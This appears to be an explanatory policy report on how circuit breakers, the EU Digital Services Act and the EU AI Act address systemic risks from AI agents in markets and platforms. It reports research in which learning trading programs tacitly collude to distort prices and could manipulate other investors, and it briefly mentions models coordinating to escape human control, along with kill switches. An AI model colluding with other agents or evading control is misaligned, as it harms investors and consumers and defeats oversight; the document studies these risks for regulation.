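The price bands faced their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling as US markets opened. Exchanges paused trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because the S&P 500 fell by only about 5%.

Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some shares in the basket had not opened or were paused, dealers could no longer work out what the fund was worth, and many stopped trading it. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell 26%, and its own price band then triggered a pause. Halts in some shares had therefore made fund prices less reliable. Halting one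 AI agent could similarly make other agents less reliable if they depend on its outputs. The exchanges later agreed that a paused share should reopen first on the exchange where it is listed.

As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each halt began after the S&P 500 had fallen 7% and lasted 15 minutes, and trading restarted in good order. Prices often kept falling afterwards, and on 16 March the index closed 12% down. A halt is meant to give buyers time to arrive, and it can reverse a fall only if the fall was a mistake. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, so the further falls don't count against the halts. A working group of exchanges and trading firms judged that the mechanism had worked as intended. Its members were assessing their own system, but the orderly restarts support their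 judgment.

### Four days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index fell past both limits on the first day. On 7 January, the first halt came 12 minutes after trading began. When the market reopened, the index reached the 7% limit in about two minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

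The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which a nearby halt speeds up selling. Suppose an investor needs cash today and the index is down 6%. If it falls one more percentage point, she can't sell until tomorrow, so she sells now at a slightly worse price. Her sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which gives other investors the same reason to hurry. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing show mathematically that a circuit breaker can lower prices and make them more volatile, which makes a halt more likely.

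The size of the magnet effect probably depends on how the halts are designed. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt traders knew the market might soon close. In the United States, the second limit is six points beyond the first and triggers only another 15-minute pause. The American working group found no sign of a magnet effect in March 2020.

AI agents could strengthen the effect. Because the limits are public, an agent can calculate the chance of a halt and sell before most people have noticed the danger. If many agents do this, their selling could begin well before prices reach the limit. Regulators could make the exact limit unpredictable, but then honest investors would not know when they could trade, and clever agents might still estimate the limit.

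### A model of AI wealth managers that sell together

Agents that never come near a limit can also harm a market. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage many individuals' savings. The simulation uses the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022 and adds the effect of the agents' own trades on prices. Each agent checks its client's risk daily and updates its opinion of each share whenever the client talks to it. Most of the agents use the same few language models, in proportion to current chatbot usage, so their opinions are similar.

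Half of the agents follow a volatility target, a common rule for limiting risk:

share of the usual investment to keep = target volatility / current volatility (at most 1)

If a client's volatility target is 12% and volatility rises to 24%, the agent sells half of the client's shares. Some agents also halve a client's investment after a loss of 15%. Either rule is sensible for one client. But all the agents measure volatility the same way, so they sell at about the same time. Their sales increase volatility, which triggers more sales.

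Kohli measured the damage by the worst 1% of five-day periods. In those periods, the agents' trading alone pushes prices down by at least 0.62% if they manage 1% of the market, 1.41% if they manage 5%, and 2.16% if they manage 15%. Agents that check risk daily and trade immediately do 1.5 to 1.9 times as much damage as older automated advisers that review each client once a month. Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 fall 8.6 percentage points deeper. They did not deepen the slower fall of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point.

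Surprisingly, the number of AI providers hardly affects this kind of selling. Agents that share an opinion mostly move money from one company's shares to another's, which disturbs individual prices but not the whole market, whereas the risk rules make everyone sell everything at once. Kohli therefore tested remedies aimed at both the rules and the models.

| Remedy | Change in the worst falls |
| --- | --- |
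| Ten equal AI providers | no clear change |
| Strong random variation in agents' opinions | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limiting agents' share of trading once it becomes too high | 35% smaller |
| Giving clients different risk limits | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Different risk limits work because the agents then sell on different days. If one client's volatility target is 10% and another's is 14%, a rise in volatility to 12% makes only the first client's agent sell. The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients. It also made the limit on trading almost unnecessary, since the limit applied on less than 1% of days, compared with about 15% when used alone.

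Provider diversity still matters when a model makes a mistake. In one test, Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days. Prices fell 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. Designating a dominant provider for supervision could therefore limit the damage from a shared error, but it would do little about risk rules that banks and apps choose for themselves.

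These results come from one researcher's simulation, in which the agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models. A language model might ignore a risk limit or sell suddenly for reasons the rules do not include. The simulation also leaves out professional traders, who could profit by buying when the agents sell or could push prices down further by selling just ahead of them. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The finding about risk rules is more believable because similar formulas led institutions to sell into the crash of October 1987.

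The model's fall of 1.41% over five days is much too small to trip a 7% circuit breaker, yet it transfers money from savers who sell low to whoever buys. To limit agents' share of trading, somebody would have to add up their trades across every platform. Kohli shows that platforms could encrypt their totals and add a little random noise, so that a regulator learns only the sum. With ten million clients, the limit works as well on the noisy sum as on the exact one.

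### AI speculators that distort prices quietly

Some trading does harm without causing a sudden fall in prices. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators that had private information about an asset's value and used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as the pricing programs in the 2020 experiment. Competing speculators would trade heavily on their information, and the price would quickly reflect it. The simulated speculators instead learned, without communicating, to trade less heavily, and they earned more than they would have under competition.

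The programs learned to avoid heavy trading in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, each program learned to punish rivals that traded too heavily, much like the sellers that retaliate against a price cut. When noise was high, the programs held back without any threat of punishment, because bad luck sometimes made heavy trading look unprofitable and they stopped trying it before they could learn otherwise. In both cases prices became less informative, and other investors paid for the programs' extra profit.

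Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports newer research by Dou and Goldstein, in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen or sell because it has fallen. The agents in Kohli's model that sell after a loss behave this way, so they would be an attractive target. A price band could limit how far speculators push a price in five minutes, but it wouldn't stop them from moving it gradually.

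### Breeden's guardrails for AI agents

The Bank of England is considering whether markets need new safeguards for AI agents. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for low-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to develop its simulations of herding and learn which features of agents cause it.

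Breeden suggested that this work explore whether markets are already resilient enough, whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, or whether regulators could add guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She also thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. The events of 2010 support this view, since the fast traders' last burst of trading lasted 14 seconds.

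These are questions for research, and the Bank has not proposed a rule, but the law firm Burges Salmon reads the speech as a significant sign of where regulation is going. In April, Breeden had rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

A kill switch for AI agents would be harder to design than a market halt. Breeden's example involves faulty models, but agents can cause a crash together when none is faulty, so the switch would need to respond to market conditions rather than defects. In 2010, many automated firms stopped trading when prices became erratic, which left fewer buyers. Switching off every AI agent in a falling market could cause the same problem, because it would remove the agents that were buying as well as those that were selling. A general halt avoids this because everyone can return for the reopening auction.

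The regulator would also need to know which orders to stop. European firms already have to identify the algorithm behind each order, but not the AI model behind the algorithm. Identifying the model too would add fairly little to compliance costs and would let an exchange see whether one model's users were all selling.

Giving agents a public goal has a different weakness. An agent that holds its client's shares to keep the market stable while others sell will lose money for that client. Customers would switch to agents without such a goal, so the requirement would have to apply to every firm. Under Kohli's varied risk limits, each client gives up less, since everyone still has protection against losses.

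### Where a halt could work outside finance

Financial halts depend on four conditions. All E-minis trade on one exchange, which can stop every trade at once. Everyone sees the same price. The exchange records events on a common clock, and European rules require the fastest traders to keep their own clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time. Regulators have agreed on a measure of trouble, such as a 7% fall, that a computer can check without judging anyone's motives. The events of 6 May show how much having a single exchange matters, because the futures recovered after a five-second pause while shares spread across different venues were still trading at a cent.

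A halt also has to cause little disruption. Most investors lose little by waiting 15 minutes, and an exchange can cancel a bad trade by changing its records.

Large online marketplaces come closest to meeting these conditions. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 price passes $23 million after 52 rounds, and one seller's price did reach $23.7 million. If Amazon had paused any offer whose price rose more than 20% in a day, it would have stopped the spiral in the first round.

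The same rule would do nothing about the two map websites that keep their prices at £6. Their prices are stable, so there is no sudden movement to detect, and a pause would only keep them at £6. The lenders that wrongly refuse the same borrowers have no common venue and no price to monitor. A regulator could order them all to stop lending, but that would hurt the creditworthy borrowers the regulator wanted to help.

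No exchange can stop driving systems that block an ambulance because they follow different conventions, and stopping the cars might block the road completely. Personal agents that bargain in private messages leave no shared record from which anyone could calculate a limit. The clinic's booking page is a central venue with a reliable clock, but 100 slots that disappear in minutes look like healthy demand. A pause would only delay the rush unless the clinic also changed how many slots each patient may hold.

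Social media feeds are a more difficult case. A platform controls its own feed, records every post to the second and could slow the spread of a rumour almost instantly. But it has no agreed measure of trouble, because a true warning about a flood can spread as fast as a false one.

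## Systemic-risk duties of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks of harm from their services every year and reduce the ones they find. Unlike a circuit breaker, the DSA has no automatic trigger. A platform has these duties even if it has never harmed anyone, but it breaks the law if it carries them out badly.

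### A threshold of 45 million users

The duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. Unlike the scoring method for banks, the DSA's test uses a single number, which the service itself normally provides.

Amazon challenged its designation in the EU's General Court, where its lawyer argued that online marketplaces "do not pose systemic risks", according to teiss' *Amazon asks court to scrap EU tech label*. The court dismissed the case. Global Freedom of Expression (2026), a case-law project at Columbia University, explains that a service above the user threshold counts as posing systemic risks. The Commission therefore needed only a user count, not the kind of damage estimate that was missing in the MetLife case.

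Counting users is a simple but crude test. Wikipedia has all of the extra duties, while a service with 44 million users has none of them, however risky its design.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act, and they have until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

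The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of EU users of this function at 159.1 million. They point out that many ChatGPT conversations involve no search, so it is unclear whether the duties cover ordinary chat. They see a case for including it, because a designated service must also assess its "related systems". Other AI tools can come under the DSA as part of a larger service, as AI Overviews do through Google's search engine.

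### Four kinds of systemic risk

The DSA does not define systemic risk. Article 34 instead lists four categories that every designated service must assess:

1. the spread of illegal content, including offers of illegal products
2. harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, media pluralism, the rights of the child and a high level of consumer protection
3. harm to public debate, elections and public security
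4. harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and harm related to gender-based violence

Only the first category requires anything illegal. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's main feed breaks the DSA because of what it calls the "rabbit hole effect" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). For example, a feed might respond to one video about dieting with 50 more. Each video can be lawful and fairly harmless, but the whole sequence can make a teenager ill, so reviewing the videos one at a time would not reveal the problem.

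The article also covers automated use. A platform must assess risks that come from its own design and from "the use made of" its service, and must examine how deliberate manipulation, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation", affects those risks. The broad wording on use covers a personal agent that posts an honest review for its user, because it applies regardless of anyone's intentions. The wording on manipulation probably does not cover such an agent, since the agent isn't manipulating anything.

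### The yearly cycle

A designated service goes through the following steps every year.

1. It assesses the severity and probability of each risk. It has to consider how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising, terms and use of data affect the risk. It must also make an assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks.
2. Under Article 35, it takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. These can include redesigning the service, adjusting its algorithms or cooperating with other platforms.
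3. It pays an independent firm to audit its compliance. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. The service then has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations.
4. It publishes the assessment, the measures, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information.

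Article 40 also allows outside researchers to act as a check on platforms. Those who pass a vetting procedure can obtain internal data to study systemic risks, and others have a right to data already public on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

The Commission supervises the whole cycle and can demand documents, inspect premises, require explanations of algorithms and fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It also works with national regulators to identify risks that recur across services (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*).

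### The fine for Temu's risk assessment

On 28 May 2026 the European Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists three faults in the 2024 assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and did not properly examine whether its recommender systems and its payments to influencers spread those products further.

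To show that Temu's assessment had underestimated the risks, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the platform and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission did not have to prove that a charger had hurt anyone or that Temu had caused an accident.

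Under the DSA, a platform's fault depends on how it manages risk, and the Commission can fine it only if the failure was intentional or negligent. Suppose two marketplaces each sell 100 dangerous chargers. The first tested samples, recognised the danger and tightened its checks, but some chargers still got through. The second copied its risk assessment from an industry report. Although the harm is the same, only the second has clearly broken Article 34, and it would have done so even if every charger had been safe.

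The distinction between process and outcome is less clear under Article 35, which requires measures to be effective. On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments, which suggested that Meta had not learned from experience. A platform can fail once despite careful work, but the same harm continuing for years suggests that its process is inadequate.

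The DSA is partly a no-fault instrument, because a platform gets its duties on the basis of its size. A platform that neglects those duties becomes a culpable party. Users can claim compensation for losses caused by a breach, but they would have to prove causation.

### X's risk reports and audits

The social network X's published reports show how an assessment can miss a danger that arises between two systems. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines X's first three annual reports. On protecting minors, the reports deal mostly with age checks and controls on minors' access to the platform. One report describes child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area", but rates X's controls as "managed" and the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

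None of the three reports assesses Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and the images spread on X. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The users who requested the images were culpable, but the scale of the harm came from combining a tool that makes images in seconds with a network that distributes them. A report on the network alone could not measure that combined effect.

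Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in either case. The argument is convincing, since users could use Grok within X. X also did not need to wait for its next annual report, because the DSA requires an assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, had "not seen evidence" that X had carried out its risk assessments in a robust and effective way. In the second audit, X received no negative opinion on any single duty, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The overall opinion was still negative, but only because the Commission had so many investigations of X under way. The second audit came before the scandal, but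 Grok was already part of X, and X did not receive a negative opinion for leaving it out of the risk reports. The Commission's own investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026.

### Companies that choose their own yardsticks

The main criticism of the DSA is that companies set the standards for judging their own work, as both X's reports and the audits illustrate. X decided what to include in its assessment, and auditors often adopt the platform's definitions. Holznagel found that Facebook's auditor, EY, had agreed in its contract not to interpret the law, and instead copied the legal text and added Facebook's definitions. Facebook defines a decision on a user's complaint as "timely" if it comes within 72 hours, and a user as posting illegal material "frequently" if they commit at least seven violations in a year.

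When EY audited YouTube's risk assessment, it inspected the scores for each risk and the reasons behind them. Holznagel saw no sign that EY had judged for itself how dangerous YouTube's design was. EY, KPMG and Deloitte said they gave no opinion on how the platforms' algorithms are designed or work. Some auditors skipped Articles 34 and 35 if the Commission was already investigating the platform, although FTI's audit of X showed that auditing them was still possible.

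KPMG compared the audits of 23 services. On the basic duty to assess risks, auditors gave about a third of the services a positive opinion without comments and nearly half a positive opinion with comments. They reached no conclusion for 18%. KPMG, which itself audits Amazon and TikTok, attributes the many comments partly to the broad and subjective wording of Articles 34 and 35, and says more guidance is needed.

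In *Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2024), a reply to its first audit, Amazon complained that the system "relies heavily on auditors' subjective interpretations" and asked for more standardised criteria. Temu told the journalist Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, that its fine was disproportionate because the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems.

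The Commission has responded by testing the assessments itself. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said after the Temu decision that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". The Commission also tested Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. It called the assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many of these children use its services, according to Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

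Letting companies choose some of their measures makes sense because a marketplace and a video feed have different dangers, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. Holznagel even regards auditors' differing interpretations as useful, since they can help clarify what the law requires. But without any shared measures, nobody can tell whether one platform is safer than another or whether the same problem is growing on all of them. For AI agents, the Commission could ask every platform for a few common figures, such as the share of posts, purchases and reviews that come from automated accounts, and let companies choose the rest.

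### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission first enforced simpler duties. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with paid verification badges, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data. These breaches are easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, because an official can open the archive and see what is missing. The Temu fine was the first for a poor risk assessment and the largest under the DSA at the time.

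| Company | Step | Duties at issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AliExpress | Binding commitments, June 2025 | Risk management, advertising transparency |
| X | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Honest design, advertising archive, data access |
| Temu | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Risk assessment |
| Meta (children under 13) | Preliminary findings, first half of 2026 | Risk assessment, protection of minors |
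| Four pornography sites | Preliminary findings, first half of 2026 | Risk assessment, protection of minors |
| TikTok (main feed) | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| Temu | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | Mitigation |
| Meta (scam advertisements) | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | Risk assessment and mitigation |

Preliminary findings are accusations the company can still answer, so most of the Commission's work on Articles 34 and 35 has not yet produced a final decision. Jahangir lists other cases at an earlier stage, including one about illegal products and addictive features on the fashion marketplace Shein.

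The second Temu case concerns the DSA's duty to mitigate risks, which is separate from the duty to assess them because an assessment is of little use if the company doesn't act on it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* describes ineffective product checks, weak moderation and ineffective penalties for sellers. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) adds that Temu classed toys and electronics as high-risk but did not prioritize them for physical checks.

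X has challenged its fine in court. The US government plans to join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed measures to correct the breaches, as reported in Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so they have more control over the result than the British tribunal has over a market investigation.

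Enforcement is slow. The Commission opened the Temu case in October 2024 and imposed the fine 19 months later. It accepted Temu's plan to correct the breach on 26 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment. This assessment, which is meant to correct the first one, is therefore due almost 28 months after the case opened.

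The DSA gives the Commission two faster ways to act. If users face serious and urgent harm, it can order interim measures against a platform that appears to be in breach. In a crisis that threatens public security or public health, it can require platforms to take action for up to three months, if the national regulators recommend it. This second power does not require a breach, so it could apply to a sudden failure among AI agents, but few such failures would be serious enough.

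### Honest agents that inflate a rating

The Commission has not yet brought a case about AI agents that act for ordinary users. The closest case is against Meta, which the Commission criticised for failing to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam advertisements, often automatically. Criminals ran those accounts, but AI agents can also do harm without deceiving anyone.

Suppose a large marketplace sells a backpack whose straps often break after a month. It has 20 reviews from people who have used it for some time. Fifteen gave it five stars and five gave it one star because of the straps, so its average is 4.0. Personal agents then buy the backpack for 980 customers because it is the cheapest one rated at least four stars. Each agent checks that the right product has arrived undamaged and posts a five-star review.

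The average is now 4.98, and the backpack moves above a sturdier one rated 4.6. Warnings about the straps have fallen from one in four reviews to one in 200. Every agent honestly reported what it knew, and the backpack is legal. A single agent's review would have raised the average only from 4.0 to 4.05.

The marketplace could discover this from its own records. It knows when each parcel arrived and when each review appeared, so it would see hundreds of similar reviews within an hour of delivery. It can also see later returns and complaints, and could check that the average rating drops back to 4.0 without the suspicious reviews. It would not know the agents' instructions or which AI models they run on, and it might mistake some careful agents for people. Researchers with access to the data could repeat the calculation and check whether the marketplace had overlooked the problem.

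Misleading ratings fall under the second category of systemic risk, which includes consumer protection. The marketplace would have to assess how its rating system responds to agents, even though it neither made the agents nor wrote the reviews. Misleading ratings for one backpack would not count as a systemic risk, but the same pattern across thousands of products might.

The simplest measure would be to ask for reviews after a month instead of on delivery. If the straps break for a quarter of the 980 customers and their agents report it, 245 agents give one star and 735 give five, and the average stays at 4.0. The marketplace could also label agents' reviews or show a separate rating for delivery. Article 35 allows such changes to a service's design and algorithms. The Commission usually leaves the choice to the company, but it can reject a plan it considers inadequate and impose daily penalties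 until the company complies.

A ban on outside agents would be a worse remedy. It would harm, for example, customers who depend on an agent because of a disability. The DSA requires platforms to consider fundamental rights when they choose their measures. A marketplace with its own shopping assistant would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger from its rivals' agents. The Commission should therefore ask for evidence that a milder measure, such as the one-month delay, would not work.

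### Harm that spreads across platforms

The DSA is weaker when the same agents use several services, because each platform assesses only its own service. Suppose three social networks each investigate a rumour once 10,000 accounts have repeated it within an hour. AI agents that summarise the news for their users repeat a false story about a bank's finances from 6,000 accounts on each network. None of the networks investigates, although the total is 18,000 accounts. Agents acting for the bank's customers then read the story and move the customers' money out of the bank.

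Platforms may share warnings with one another, and Article 35 lists such cooperation as a possible measure. The Commission receives every platform's assessment and could notice a common pattern. But the assessments arrive once a year, and no platform has to assess the combined effect of activity across all of them. The withdrawals take place in banking apps, which the DSA's systemic-risk duties do not cover. Financial regulators would see the withdrawals but not necessarily the posts that prompted them.

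A platform can be responsible for harm that results from the use of its service, even when the loss occurs elsewhere. The scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram typically sent people to other websites, where they might enter their payment details, but the Commission still expected Meta to deal with the risk. In the Temu case, the Commission objected that the company had not assessed how influencers' promotions could spread illegal products. The law professor Catalina Goanta told Jahangir that a marketplace must understand the consequences of its operations, even when those consequences extend to other systems.

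The duties apply only when a designated service is involved. If two personal agents bargain through a private connection, there is no platform to assess the risks, and a clinic's own booking page has far fewer than the 45 million users required for designation. Even on a designated platform, the duties fall on the platform, not the companies that make the agents. The EU's AI Act binds some of those companies, but it defines systemic risk differently.

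ChatGPT's designation could narrow this gap. If OpenAI's shopping and booking agents count as systems related to its search engine, the company will have to assess what they do together on other companies' websites. OpenAI has information that no marketplace has, including its agents' instructions and how many of them are pursuing the same offer. The Commission has not said whether the designation covers these agents.

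## Duties of AI model developers and incident reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce what it defines as systemic risks. It will also require companies that sell AI for sensitive uses, such as protecting a power network, to report serious incidents.

### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies its rules on systemic risk to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Most AI agents that use language run on such a model. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the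 EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products built on the models.

The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which could exclude many failures among agents. Simple Q-learning programs can keep prices high, and a short script could double-book a clinic. A developer could therefore plausibly argue that these risks have little to do with advanced capabilities. The Commission could also plausibly answer that only a capable model can shop, book and bargain in thousands of markets at once.

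The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. With half as many tokens, the total would be below the threshold.

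The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a developer above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission can update the criteria. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it. But the presumption of systemic risk depends only on how a company trained the model, so it does not indicate how agents built on the model will react to one another.

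### The steps in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. According to Holistic AI's *Article 55*, the text has not changed since lawmakers adopted it.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed steps. Developers can sign the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs must do the following before it releases a model.

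1. It lists the systemic risks the model could pose. The list must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with limits it has set in advance, and leaves a safety margin.
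4. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It may not proceed until it judges every risk acceptable.
5. It sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must normally update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable.

As with the DSA, the company largely chooses its own limits, but the AI Office receives its reasoning and test results, including random samples of what the model did in each relevant test.

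### Whether developers must consider other firms' agents

The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's interactions with other AI systems and its tendency towards "colluding" or "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. Developers that have signed the Code must analyse the relevant sources of each risk, so they can't treat a model as if it operated alone. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, call the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions between AI systems.

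The acknowledgement is limited because interactions count only as a possible cause of some other risk. A developer must ask whether its model might work with another to escape human control, since loss of control is on the compulsory list. It has to ask whether its shopping agents keep prices high only if it has already identified that as a systemic risk. The Code gives it some reason to identify that risk by naming economic security and critical infrastructure among the examples to consider.

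The Code's measure on testing suggests simulations but does not mention other firms' agents. A developer could still test its agents against its rivals', because many AI companies sell access to their models. Ten developers form 45 pairs, but each would need to test only the nine that include its own model. Choosing the agents' instructions is harder, because customers write them and usually keep them private. Wording strongly affects how language-model agents behave, so a test with the wrong instructions might miss the problem.

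### Who reports a serious incident

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

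High prices are not on the list, and a missed clinic appointment counts only if the patient's health suffers seriously.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to the authority in the country where the incident happened. These include systems for deciding who gets credit and for keeping power networks safe. The provider is normally the company that sells the system under its own name. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office, and the Code sets their deadlines.

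| Harm | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | no separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

*Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The deadlines in the table are the latest possible dates, counted from when the provider or the business using the system learns of the incident. Under the Code, model developers' deadlines run only from when they learn that their model was involved.

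The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must tell the Commission about every serious incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law-firm network act legal, points out that a report by a model developer is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it easier to report a harm that may have been nobody's fault.

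### A duty that applies to almost nobody yet

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds no providers until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed those rules, but not Article 73, to 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

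The Act will cover a high-risk system put on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers tend to update AI agents often, so many agents will lose this exemption, but a system that controls a power line might run unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### The criticism of the draft guidance

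The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. In the Tech Policy Press article *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft assumes each incident involves one system, one event and a single line of cause and effect. They want the guidance to recognise that interactions between systems can cause unexpected behaviour, and that many small events can add up to serious harm. They also want a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents.

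Article 73 is broader than this criticism suggests. It covers harm that a system leads to "indirectly" and does not require the system to be the only cause, so two providers could each have to report the same incident. The critics are right that each provider reports on its own system and that nobody has to explain how the systems combined. They are only partly right about outsiders. The Act already lets anyone complain to an authority and protects whistleblowers, but neither route is designed for reporting incidents.

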